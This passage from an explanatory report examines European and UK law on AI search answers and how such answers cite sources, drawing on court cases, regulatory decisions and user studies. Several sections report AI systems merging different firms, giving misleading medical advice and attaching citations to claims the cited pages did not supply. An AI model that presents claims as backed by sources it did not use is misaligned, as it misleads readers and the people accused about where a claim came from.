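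The court rejected the application on 10 September 2025 (case 2-06 O 271/25) but accepted much of the surgeons' legal argument. According to PPC Land, it relied on the Federal Cartel Office's finding that Google dominates search in Germany, and thought it sufficiently likely that overviews reduce visits to other websites. The judges considered it "entirely possible" that an objectively false overview could be an unreasonable obstruction. They were thinking particularly of medical information, and borrowed strict accuracy standards from health advertising law.

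The surgeons lost because the judges read the overview as a whole. Bullet points straight after the alarming sentence explained that surgeons loosen the ligaments, so the court found that an ordinary reader would understand the operation correctly. heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes the sentence as an error that the context corrected and that wasn't serious enough to be unreasonable. Both explanations depend on people reading past the first sentence. Many probably do when the correction is in the next line, but an operator shouldn't expect a court to be as lenient when the correction is at the bottom of a long overview.

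Summarizing did change Google's position here. The surgeons argued that a false text above the results keeps patients from reaching the websites below it, and that a false page in a list of ten links doesn't. According to heise online, the court left open whether the text was Google's own statement, though PPC Land reports that the court was unwilling to let Google treat the text as purely third-party information. The judges also doubted Google's claim that it couldn't influence what its AI wrote. If a later court requires only a false statement and an obstructed business, an overview that accurately repeats a mistaken web page could also be unlawful.

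The surgeons also invoked the EU's Digital Markets Act, which bars the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings. This argument failed because the court regarded the overview as part of the search results, not a separate Google product. The overview didn't send patients to a rival clinic that worked with Google.

Competition law is a narrow remedy for false medical information. It protects businesses that a dominant company obstructs, so a patient who believed the overview and put off treatment would probably have no claim under it. Section 19 would also not cover a false answer from a small operator.

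### Imitation perfumes and trademarks

In the case before LG Berlin II, the perfume distributor objected to answers naming cheap imitations of its brands. It complained that the answers exploited its trademarks, even if everything in them was true. Under EU trademark law, the owner has to show that the defendant used the mark in its own commercial communication, which roughly means to promote its own business.

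Two rulings of the EU Court of Justice guided the Berlin judges. In 2010 the court held that Google doesn't itself use a trademark when it lets advertisers buy the brand name as a keyword, even though they pay Google for it. In 2022, in a case about Louboutin shoes on Amazon, it held that a marketplace may be using a mark if ordinary users could think it is selling the goods itself. That might happen if the marketplace puts its own logo on other sellers' offers and stores and ships their goods. The Berlin judges thought it far-fetched that anyone would connect a search engine with the perfumes it mentions. They did not change their view because advertisements for imitations appeared above some of the overviews, under the heading "sponsored products".

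So summarizing didn't change the operator's position in trademark law. This result doesn't depend much on the court's disputed view that users see an overview as other people's content. A court that treated every overview as Google's own content could still compare Google to a magazine, which doesn't sell perfume by publishing its own article about imitation perfumes.

The distributor's claim under unfair-competition law failed because the statute it relied on lets competitors sue, and a search engine doesn't compete with a perfume business. The judges also found that the operator promoted the imitators' sales at most as a by-product, since the sellers paid nothing for the links in the answers and the distributor hadn't shown that the answers favoured advertisers. Evidence of such favouritism could change the outcome, and it may matter more as operators sell advertising around their answers,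 which OpenAI began to do in Europe in August 2026.

### Correcting what an answer says about a person

EU data-protection law covers information about people whether or not it harms their reputation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and lets people demand that a company correct errors about them and, in some circumstances, erase the data. The UK kept nearly the same rules after leaving the EU. Pellbrook Roofing couldn't use these rights, because they belong to living people, not companies, but its owner could. One forum member explained that the roofers were late because the owner was in hospital. An overview that repeated this would be true and would hardly lower anyone's opinion of the owner, but it would disclose health information, which the GDPR protects more strictly than most other data.

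The EU Court of Justice applied an earlier version of these rules to search engines in *Google Spain* (2014). A search for Mario Costeja González's name led to two newspaper notices from 1998 about a property auction to recover his social security debts. The newspaper had published them lawfully and could keep them online, but the court held Google responsible for its own handling of the data. A person can therefore require Google to stop listing a page in searches for their name if the information is no longer relevant, unless the public has a stronger interest in finding it there.

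In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), two people in the investment business asked Google to delist articles that criticised their companies and, they said, contained false claims. The court held that a person requesting delisting must show that the information, or a significant part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. They don't have to win a case against the publisher first, and the search engine operator doesn't have to investigate the facts. If the evidence is insufficient, the operator can keep the link, and the person can turn to a regulator or a court. An operator that learns of such proceedings has to warn users that the page's accuracy is disputed.

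Delisting removes a page from the results for a person's name without correcting the page, which stays online and can still be found through other searches. A generated sentence needs a different remedy because there may be no page to delist. If an overview merged two people's histories, delisting both accurate articles would punish the publishers and deprive readers of information, even though the mistake was in the overview.

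An answer can also be inaccurate because it omits a date. Suppose an overview in 2010 had stated that Costeja González owed social security debts. Each source would have been accurate about 1998, but the overview would have been false, so he could have asked Google to correct it instead of arguing that an old notice was no longer relevant.

The reasoning in *TU and RE* is also less favourable to an operator that writes answers. The court did not require Google to investigate because the claims were in other people's articles. If the dispute is about whether an overview matches its sources, the operator has both texts, and a data-protection regulator could reasonably expect it to compare them, as LG München I did. If the overview does match its source, the person complaining would probably still need to show that the source is wrong.

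Making a correction is also harder than removing a link. Removing a page from the results for someone's name may not be enough, because the system also runs its own queries, some of which may not contain the name, and the operator would have to exclude the page from those too. If the error comes from the model's training, there may be no page to exclude. In April 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and that filtering the person's name would block everything else about them as well. A system that searches the web can do better by retrieving a page with the right date and writing from that.

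### The Digital Services Act's duties on systemic risk

Besides providing liability exemptions, the Digital Services Act requires "very large" search engines and platforms to assess the systemic risks they create and take measures to reduce them. A service can become "very large" once it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections, public health, minors and people's wellbeing. Lawful content can cause all of those harms, so these duties can cover propaganda and bad medical advice that no one could sue over.

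AI Overviews and AI Mode fall under these duties as parts of Google Search, which has been designated a very large search engine since 2023. Google told AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator, that the two features are functions of Google Search and not separate services, according to AGCOM's *Delibera n. 104/26/CONS* (2026). Ferrari (2025) reports in *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA* that Google also sent the European Commission a risk assessment of AI Overviews before launching them in the EU.

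ChatGPT joined Google Search and Microsoft's Bing in this category on 31 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026) describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it can answer by searching the web. The companies declared 364 million monthly EU users for Google Search, 159.1 million for ChatGPT and 119 million for Bing, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI already had to follow the Act's general rules for search engines, but the additional duties begin only around the turn of the year.

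It is less clear which rules apply when ChatGPT answers from its training without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026) point out that the user figure covers only ChatGPT's search function, which is a fraction of its use. They suggest that the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If it doesn't, the same bad medical advice could fall inside or outside the assessment depending on whether ChatGPT had searched.

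Regulators in Italy and Germany have asked the Commission to examine Google's AI Overviews under these rules. Italy's regulator, AGCOM, made its request on 29 April 2026 after a complaint from Italian newspaper publishers. Much of the complaint was about lost visits to their sites, but the publishers also argued that overviews can spread invented or misleading information that users can't easily verify. AGCOM added that the feature comes bundled with ordinary search, so people use it without choosing to. Google questioned whether AGCOM had the power to request information from it, but responded.

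As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have opened formal proceedings under the Act over AI Overviews or ChatGPT's answers, though it did open an investigation in January into the social network X over its use of the Grok chatbot. These cases are slow. The online shop Temu became a very large platform in May 2024, and the Commission fined it €200 million two years later for failing to assess the risks of illegal products on its site, according to PPC Land's chronology. On the same timetable, a decision about ChatGPT would come in 2028.

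The systemic-risk rules also don't give individuals a right to have an answer changed. The operator assesses its own risks, auditors check the work, and the Commission can fine a company that neglects those risks. A parent who finds dangerous advice in an overview can only hope that it is part of a pattern someone else is tracking. Researchers can look for such patterns because the Act lets them request companies' internal data. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign and research group, has used this right to ask how many people still visit websites after seeing an overview. But researchers had withdrawn six of the eight data requests that Germany's coordinator received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land.

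### Content provider and intermediary at once

Summarizing can also free an operator from some of the Act's rules. Oster and Busch (2026), in *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen*, a legal opinion for Germany's media regulators, conclude that a generated answer is normally the operator's own content, except when users can clearly see that the system is only reproducing what others wrote. On this view, the operator loses the liability exemptions for other people's content but may also escape the Act's procedures for that content, such as the rules on handling complaints. Oster and Busch call this a regulatory gap.

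In July 2026 the media regulators took much the same view in decisions on AI Overviews and Perplexity. Reuters' *German media regulator says Google's AI Overviews subject to German media law* reports that they classed both companies as content providers. They also treated the links beside the answers as a separate activity that can make an operator a media intermediary, which must explain how it selects and ranks sources. The Decoder's *Germany puts Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity under media law* lists the violations they found as missing transparency information in both cases, the lack of a German representative for Perplexity, and the way Google's overviews push links to journalism down the page. None of these concerned a harmful statement. The decisions took effect immediately, and Google said it would appeal.

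### The UK's Online Safety Act

In Britain, the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot that searches more than one website or database, according to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025). A chatbot is outside the Act if it doesn't search, doesn't connect its user with other people and can't produce pornography. Ofcom's *Register of categorised services* now lists Google Search, Bing, ChatGPT Search and Facebook's Feed Deep Dive as Category 2A, the group of search services with extra duties. Slaughter and May's *OSA categorisation* notes that for ChatGPT and Facebook, the listing covers only the search function.

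The Act requires search services to reduce the risk that users encounter illegal content and that children encounter harmful content, such as encouragement to starve or injure themselves. It treats whatever a search engine presents in response to a request as a search result, so the same duties seem to apply whether it links to a source or summarizes it. But the Act counts content as illegal only if it is criminal, and false health advice to adults usually isn't. Defamation isn't a crime in England either, so Pellbrook couldn't use the Act.

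Parliament has begun to deal with chatbots that don't search. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that the Act lets ministers make regulations about AI-generated content, but this power is also limited to illegal content.

### Readers who follow bad advice

A reader who falls ill after following an overview might try product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods, but the nearest precedent is discouraging. An Austrian newspaper printed a home remedy for rheumatic pain that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed it suffered a toxic skin reaction. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice held that wrong advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product.

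The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, including AI systems. Its preamble excludes information as such, so courts will have to decide whether a dangerous overview comes from faulty software or is just wrong information. If the system invents a dose that no source contains, the injured reader can argue that the software malfunctioned. If it accurately repeats a dose from a bad website, the software has arguably worked as designed, and the case looks much more like the one about the horseradish remedy.

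### Harmful answers that no rule reaches

Suppose a pro-Russian website publishes an essay arguing that Ukraine provoked the war and should accept Russia's terms. Someone asks why the war began, and an overview calmly and accurately summarizes the essay. The summary doesn't accuse any identifiable person, obstruct any business or contain personal data. Publishing the essay is lawful in most of Europe, and so is summarizing it. The Digital Services Act might require the operator to consider how often this happens, but it doesn't make the answer unlawful.

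The result could change if the EU had sanctioned the website. Since 2022 the EU has barred operators from helping to distribute content by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, and the Commission has told search engines that the ban covers links to that content. It is unclear whether a model's paraphrase of an RT article is still RT's content. If it isn't, the ban would cover a link to the article but not a summary of it.

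The same gap covers an overview that accurately reports Richard Lynn's national IQ scores, or one that lists the supposed benefits of raw milk and leaves out the risk of infection. Most of these rules also don't apply to an overview that tells an adult to refuse a vaccine, unless the reader is injured and successfully argues that the software was defective. In the United States, the First Amendment would prevent the government from banning most such answers.

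The lack of a rule against accurate summaries of lawful propaganda is partly deliberate. Such a rule would also catch a historian's summary, and a regulator would have to decide which lawful opinions are too harmful to repeat. But readers of the original essay can see who published it, while readers of an AI summary may not. The EU's AI Act requires some AI-written text about matters of public interest to be labeled as such, but the label doesn't identify whose argument the text repeats. Oster and Busch want the German states to require AI search engines to name their sources and link to them. That would leave the propaganda in the answer but tell readers where it came from.

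## How should a generated answer attribute and cite its sources?

Oster and Busch want AI search engines to name their sources and link to them, and an answer can do either without the other. Attribution tells the reader in the sentence itself who makes the claim, while a citation is a link after the sentence to a page offered as support. "According to a member of a home-repair forum" is an attribution even if no link follows it. "Pellbrook Roofing takes customers' deposits and then disappears", followed by a link symbol, has a citation but no attribution, so a reader who doesn't click won't learn that the claim came from a forum.

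### Four versions of the roofing answer

An operator could present the complaint about Pellbrook Roofing, the invented firm, in any of these formats.

| Format | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Bare link | Pellbrook Roofing takes customers' deposits and then disappears. (link symbol) |
| Named source | A member of a home-repair forum complained in March 2023 that Pellbrook Roofing had kept a £900 deposit. (link symbol) |
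| Quoted extract | One person has complained online about a lost deposit. Beside the sentence: "Pellbrook Roofing take deposits and vanish. £900 gone. AVOID!!" (home-repair forum, March 2023) |
| Note of disagreement | In March 2023 a forum member accused Pellbrook Roofing of keeping a £900 deposit. In May another said its roofers came three weeks late but did a good job. (link symbol) |

A bare link helps only users who click it, and it disappears when someone reads the answer aloud or copies the sentence into a message.

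If an answer names and dates its source in the sentence itself, the user knows without clicking that an accusation came from one forum post, and how old the post is. But naming the wrong source can do more harm than naming none, because readers trust the claim as if that source had made it. James Keene alleges that this happened to him when an overview cited Wikipedia as the source for his supposed life sentence.

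A quoted extract lets the user quickly compare the answer with its source, and it preserves the source's capitals and exclamation marks. Extracts would also reveal the error in the merged claim that the firm's owner has a fraud conviction, because the quoted newspaper text would include the name Pellbrook Roofcare. They can't show what the operator left out, such as the second member's reply.

Only the last version includes that reply, and at 29 words it is less than half the length of the median overview in Pew's sample. This format can mislead too. The two posts don't contradict each other, so the answer should report what each person wrote instead of saying that "sources disagree". If one side has no evidence, reporting both makes a baseless claim look respectable. Some overviews did this when they presented the conspiracy theory about 15-minute cities as one side of a legitimate debate.

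### How a search engine produces its links

In the simplest method, the model writes its answer, sometimes without reading any pages, and the system then searches for pages that match each sentence and links to them. This works with almost any model, but the extra search takes time and computing power. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that these links can't show where a sentence came from, because the system picks them after the model has finished writing. The search also targets pages that agree with the sentence. For the sentence about vanishing deposits, it would find the forum post and its two copies, but it wouldn't look for reports from satisfied customers.

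Alternatively, the model can write the links as it goes. The system numbers the retrieved pages and instructs the model to put a page's number after each sentence that relies on that page. This takes only one pass, and *C²-Cite* (2026) describes it as efficient but dependent on how precisely the model follows the format. Models sometimes leave the number out. When they include it, it often refers to a whole page, so the user has to search for the relevant line.

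Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared four systems that add citations after writing an answer with four that cite as they write, nearly all running on the same small model. Two experts from a university library found that the cited evidence supported every claim in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards, and in 69% of answers with citations added during writing. The result depended on the task. In a fact-checking test, citing during writing scored 94% for correctness but covered only 27% of the relevant sources, while adding citations afterwards scored 75% and 74%. Citing during writing was also slower overall, especially in the more elaborate systems, even though it can be done in one pass.

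A third method starts with quotations. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, describe a system that works in this order:

1. The model copies out relevant passages word for word. A program looks for each one in the source pages and discards any it can't find.
2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence it plans to write.
3. It writes the sentences one at a time, each from its own group of passages, which then serve as the citation.

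Each sentence needs its own call to the model, so the answer costs more to produce. When the researchers tested the system on answering questions, the cited text for each sentence averaged 65 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 2,153 for a system that wrote links along the way. An automatic check found support for 79% of the first system's sentences, against 50% for the other system, which left 27% of its sentences without a link. When the task was summarizing several documents, starting with quotations reduced the share of supported sentences from 89% to 80%.

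Choosing quotations first doesn't prevent every mistake. In the first step, the model could leave out the happy customer. In the second, it could group the forum complaint with the newspaper's report of the fraud conviction. The merged sentence would then be based on two genuine quotations, but a user who could see them would have a fair chance of noticing that the names differ.

### Did the sentence come from the page it cites?

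A page supports a sentence if it contains the claim, but it is the sentence's origin only if the model took the claim from it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful when both are true. In their example, a model is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" It learned the answer in training, so it could write "Berlin" without reading anything and then link to a page that supports the sentence but is not its origin. It might even link to a page about Berlin's nightlife because that page contains the word "Berlin".

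To test how often something like this happens, the researchers used Command R+, a Cohere model built to cite its sources. They pasted a short phrase from one of its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", into a different passage and asked the question again. When the passage was relevant but previously uncited, the model now cited it in 57% of cases, compared with 12% for unrelated passages.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a smaller model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers added four words from this answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still there. The citation moved in this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of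 questions about Wikipedia articles, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on questions about other web pages.

Khan and Bhuyan also ran the test without planting anything, which cast doubt on the 55% rate that Wallat and colleagues had reported for passages the answer already cited for another statement. A passage chosen because the answer cites it will usually be cited again, with or without a planted phrase. The 57% result doesn't have this problem. It is still much higher than Khan and Bhuyan's figures, probably because they used a different model and counted only citations attached to the original claim.

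These experiments may exaggerate the problem a little, because the pasted words give the doctored passage some connection to the claim. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran a stricter test in *Cited but Unused*. They took questions whose answers included a date, changed the date everywhere in the retrieved pages, and asked again. If a model still gave the old date, it had answered from memory rather than from the pages. Across six models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory. The four larger models cited a source for 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as for claims they had taken from the pages. None of the cited pages supported the claims from memory, because the researchers had removed the original date from all of them.

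Software that checks whether a page supports a claim did no better than chance at catching claims made from memory. On one model, it scored these claims higher on average than the genuine ones, although none of the pages cited for the claims from memory contained the date in question.

The models in this experiment were much smaller than the ones behind today's search engines, and some of the effect is reasonable. When the researchers moved a date by more than a century instead of two to five years, the models relied on memory more often, as a careful person might, but a careful person wouldn't then cite the page with the impossible date. In about a quarter of its answers, the largest model did better by giving both the page's date and the date it remembered, and saying that the source seemed wrong.

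A user deciding whether to pay Pellbrook a deposit mainly needs to know whether the page supports the accusation. The model's memory probably contributes little to the answer anyway, since earlier research that Abbas and colleagues cite found that models recall well-known subjects and fail on obscure ones.

Where a model got a claim matters more for harmful claims it has seen many times. Suppose a model writes one of Richard Lynn's national IQ figures from memory and links to a university page that quotes the figure in order to criticize it. Because the page contains the number, the citation might pass a simple check for whether the source supports the claim, and readers would think the university vouched for the figure. The origin also matters to an operator that wants to show a court that a sentence came from somebody's post, because a link doesn't prove that the model took the sentence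 from there.

The links can also be a poor guide to which pages shaped an answer. In an example from *ProvenAI* (2026), an answer correctly said whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and it cited the two correct pages. But when the researchers removed the ten retrieved pages one at a time, removing one of the cited pages made little difference, while removing any of seven uncited pages changed the answer or its citations. A website can also gain some credit for a claim by changing its layout. In a *CITECHOICE* (2026) experiment, turning a page's prose into a list without changing a word raised the researchers' measure of how much citation credit the page received by an estimated 6.7 percentage points.

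### What links do to readers

Most people never open the links in a generated answer, so it matters how seeing them affects trust. *Human Trust in AI Search*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study, tested this on US adults in spring 2024, using Google's overviews on nine topics, including gun control and vaccines. About 800 people saw the overviews without links, and a similar number saw the same text with links. The links raised average trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. People with links also spent about six seconds longer on each page and clicked slightly more, but those whose first overview contained a bad link trusted it no less.

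That increase in trust is small, and readers would have found the bad links hard to notice. The researchers replaced only one link in an overview, usually with a broken one that looked normal until somebody clicked it. They also found a bad citation in one of Google's original overviews, which answered a question about fighting inflation partly with measures against deflation and cited an article about deflation.

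Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, while others saw one or five. Some of those who saw citations got unrelated links, taken from other participants' questions. People trusted answers with citations more than answers without, but five citations did not increase trust more than one. They trusted answers with random links less than answers with relevant ones.

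Participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over it, but they did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%). When they checked answers with random links, they trusted those answers about as much as answers with no links (7.55 against 7.73). Checking therefore seemed to remove the unearned trust, though the experiment can't show whether checking made people suspicious or whether people who were already suspicious were more likely to check.

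*Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also found that people tended to prefer answers with more citations. Participants asked a question, read answers from two unnamed AI search tools, and voted for the better one, giving over 12,000 votes in total. In a sample of about 800 conversations, the researchers checked whether the citations supported the claims, and found that irrelevant citations predicted the winner almost as strongly as supporting ones (weights of 0.27 and 0.29). Voters also slightly favoured answers that cited social media and community sites, and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia.

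These are only correlations, and longer answers also won more often. But an operator that improves its product by following users' votes would have almost as much reason to add an irrelevant link as a supporting one. Satisfaction surveys wouldn't reveal the problem either. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people clicked on ChatGPT's references about 12% of the time and hovered over them 22% of the time. The other chatbots' references got even less attention, yet most satisfaction scores were above 4, even for a chatbot with less accurate references.

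### When links do help

The best evidence that links can reduce mistakes comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). The researchers gave 308 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with an AI tool's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people answered correctly.

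| What people saw | When the tool was right | When the tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Adding links to an answer without an explanation helped people whether the tool was right or wrong. Explanations made people follow the tool more in both cases. An AI overview usually contains both links and an explanation, and in that combination the links raised people's accuracy by only about six points when the tool was wrong.

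People who clicked the links benefited most. When the tool was wrong, those who opened a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, against 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. But 189 of the 308 never clicked, even though they were in a paid study about answering questions correctly. People at home click less, so they would probably gain less. All the links in the study also led to real, relevant pages, which can't be assumed of an AI overview.

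The same experiment shows why links can be dangerous. When the tool gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Fewer people agreed with the wrong answer when it had links, but 68% still did. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the wider research, where access to sources may help people spot wrong answers but citations can also increase trust when the support is weak.

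The best format also depends on whose interests are considered. If the tool were right nine times out of ten, people would answer about 74% of questions correctly with an explanation and links, and about 69% with links alone. Links alone would lead to more correct answers only if the tool were wrong more than about 43% of the time, so most users are better off with the explanation. A firm that the tool falsely accuses would prefer links alone, because 77% of people accepted a wrong answer that had an explanation and links, compared with 68% when it had only links.

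Links also have a benefit that these experiments don't measure, which is that one motivated person who opens them can discover a mistake that affects everyone. Because the overviews listed their sources, Wolf River Electric and the Munich publishers could point out that those pages didn't support the main accusations. An operator therefore shouldn't remove citations just because they make some readers too trusting. It would do better to remove links that don't support the sentence they're attached to, and to show more of the evidence where people will see it without clicking.

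### Which other designs reduce mistakes?

Colouring doubtful statements has worked in one setting, the car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues, where red marks on unreliable numbers roughly doubled the share of people who chose the right car. *Human Trust in AI Search* tested green highlighting for statements with supporting evidence online and orange for those with conflicting evidence. The highlighting lowered trust in the answers by 0.16 points on average, and trust was a further 0.34 points lower for answers with only orange marks than for answers with both colours. Readers with highlighting also spent about five seconds less on each page, so the marks didn't seem to make them examine the answer more closely.

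Lower trust may be the right response when the evidence conflicts. But the researchers asked how much people trusted each answer as a whole, so their results don't show whether readers doubted the right sentences.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarizes a randomized experiment in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with AI advice. The researchers tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied the answer. Each made people less likely to accept wrong advice in at least some versions of the test, but they generally didn't help people decide when to rely on the AI. Some participants became more confident after relying on it badly.

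Quoted extracts look more promising, but the evidence for them comes from people whose task was to check claims. In the study by Slobodkin and colleagues, citing short passages instead of whole documents cut the effort of human fact-checkers by more than half. That should help a journalist or an accused firm, but it doesn't show that somebody choosing a roofer would read the extract. In the user study of chatbots, though, people hovered over references more often than they clicked on them, so an operator could show the quotation on hover, or print it under the sentence, which also works on a phone.

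There doesn't appear to be an experiment testing whether people make better decisions when a sentence names its source than when it only includes a link. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) notes that few user studies have compared different kinds of supporting information. The argument for naming the source is still strong, because readers who don't know that an accusation came from one anonymous post can't take that into account. But readers might skim past "a forum member complained" and remember only that Pellbrook keeps deposits.

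Notes of disagreement have slightly more evidence behind them, though it is indirect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, a few of the tool's wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. One answered "yes" to the question about Brazil, then gave population figures showing that fewer than half of South Americans live there. People got 30.3% of these questions right, compared with 16.7% when a wrong answer came with a consistent explanation. The researchers hadn't assigned the contradictions at random, and the questions differed. Still, the result suggests that people notice a conflict when it is on the page, whereas most don't notice one behind a link.

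An operator can use a simpler citation format where a mistake would do little harm and the user would soon discover it. A bare link is enough for the boiling time of an egg, for example. For an accusation against a named person or firm, the answer should name the source and date in the sentence, quote the words it relies on, and include any reply the system has found. In the roofing example, naming the forum member adds ten words to the bare version, and including the second member's reply adds another eleven.

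## What can an operator do about objectionable sources?

An operator has to decide what to do with a page before it can attribute a claim the page contains. It can leave the page out of the answer, show links without an answer, report the claim, say it is false, or refuse to answer the question.

If someone searched for "is Pellbrook Roofing a scam", each choice would put something different on the page.

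| Choice | What the user might see |
|---|---|
| Leave the forum out | An overview of the firm's services and opening hours, with no complaint |
| Withhold the overview | Ordinary results, including the forum thread |
| Report the claim | In March 2023 a forum member complained of losing a £900 deposit. In May another said the roofers came late but did a good job. |
| Deny the claim | Pellbrook Roofing is not the firm in the fraud case. That was Pellbrook Roofcare. |
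| Refuse | I can't answer questions about whether a business is dishonest. |

### Leaving a source out

The operator can exclude a page when the system retrieves its sources, or rank it so low that the model rarely reads it. Google may demote a whole site if it finds many violations of its content policies there. Google stated in May 2026 that its spam policies, which target tricks for getting pages ranked, also apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026).

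Spam rules would help Pellbrook a little. They cover scraping, which means copying other sites' pages, so they might remove the two copies that made one complaint look like three. They wouldn't remove the original post, because an angry customer's complaint isn't spam, even if it's false.

Filtering out poor sources wouldn't prevent the most damaging sentence in the example, which wrongly says Pellbrook's owner was convicted of fraud. The report of the conviction came from a local newspaper that any sensible filter would keep. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, calls this kind of error entity conflation. To prevent it, the system would have to check that two pages concern the same firm, for example by comparing names and towns, before the model combines them.

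Users can see the result and complain when a filter lets a bad page through, but they notice nothing when it wrongly removes a good one, and that page's author may never find out. An operator therefore hears mostly about bad pages that got through, and is likely to respond by filtering more.

### What a filter can hide

Excluding a page is also a judgment about it, and that judgment can be wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 roofing firms are fraudulent, and that half of the fraudulent firms and 5% of the honest ones have an anonymous complaint online. Then 50 fraudulent firms and 495 honest ones have a complaint.

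An operator that excludes every anonymous complaint protects the 495 honest firms but hides warnings about the 50 fraudulent ones. Restating every complaint as fact would give customers those warnings, but it would also falsely accuse the honest firms. If the answer instead gives one undisputed complaint and its date, a sensible reader can conclude that the firm is probably honest but that asking for references is wise.

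Medical filters involve a similar trade-off. Google's rules for Search features, the panels and boxes it adds to the ordinary links, exclude content that contradicts scientific or medical consensus. That keeps out useless cancer cures, but in 1984 it would also have kept out Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's argument that bacteria were involved in stomach ulcers, because most doctors disagreed. They later won a Nobel Prize. The rule is reasonable for a parent looking up a baby's fever, since the consensus is nearly always the better guide. But if someone asks what a treatment's critics say, an answer that leaves the critics out is wrong.

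### Showing only the links

If an operator withholds the overview, it makes no claim of its own, and the accusation is again just a forum post with a name and a date on it. Google's *AI features and your website* notes that overviews often don't appear. The company tries to withhold them when the web has little good information on a subject, as is the case for most small roofing firms.

AI Mode follows similar rules. Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025) says that AI Mode generally shows web results instead when confidence in an answer is low, and aims to do the same when a search suggests that someone is in danger of self-harm. The March 2025 edition also said that overviews might not appear for breaking news. Google dropped that sentence from the May edition, but this doesn't prove that it changed the system.

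When the operator withholds an overview, the user spends more time searching and still sees the forum thread among the links. The operator can also withhold overviews too narrowly, as a case from January 2026 suggests. The Guardian had reported that Google's overviews gave misleading health information. The OECD's *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, mentions dangerous recommendations for people with cancer and liver disease. One overview listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, so a reader with liver disease might have thought their results were fine.

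Google then stopped showing overviews for two of the searches, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests. Several news outlets checked what had changed:

- The Guardian found that "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", which ask much the same thing, still produced overviews.
- Several hours after the Guardian published this, TechCrunch found no overview for any of these searches, according to TechBriefly's *Google removes AI Overviews from medical queries* (2026).
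- Two days later the two original searches still had none, as Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reported.

Google's first removal of AI Overviews for certain medical queries missed obvious rewordings, and Google may have widened it after a newspaper pointed them out. Google told reporters that it doesn't comment on individual removals, so the overviews could also have disappeared for some other reason. It also said its clinicians had found that much of the disputed information was not inaccurate (Ha 2026, *Google removes AI Overviews for certain medical queries*).

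Android Authority's *Google AI Overviews pulled over wrong medical advice* (2026) notes that Google removed overviews for specific phrases, not for health searches as a whole. The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, welcomed the removal but thought it left the underlying problem unsolved, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Later evidence supports the charity's view. When Agnoli and colleagues put thousands of health questions to Google eight months later, they still found overviews giving advice that doctors had specifically warned against.

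### Reporting the claim or denying it

If the answer reports the complaint with its author, date and reply, customers are warned without the operator vouching for the complaint. But the answer also brings the accusation to people who would never have opened the thread, and in a common-law country the operator may still have to prove that the accusation is true. Mistakes are relatively easy to catch, because the user knows which page to check. False balance is harder to spot, and Google concedes that AI Mode may occasionally treat two things as alike when they aren't equivalent.

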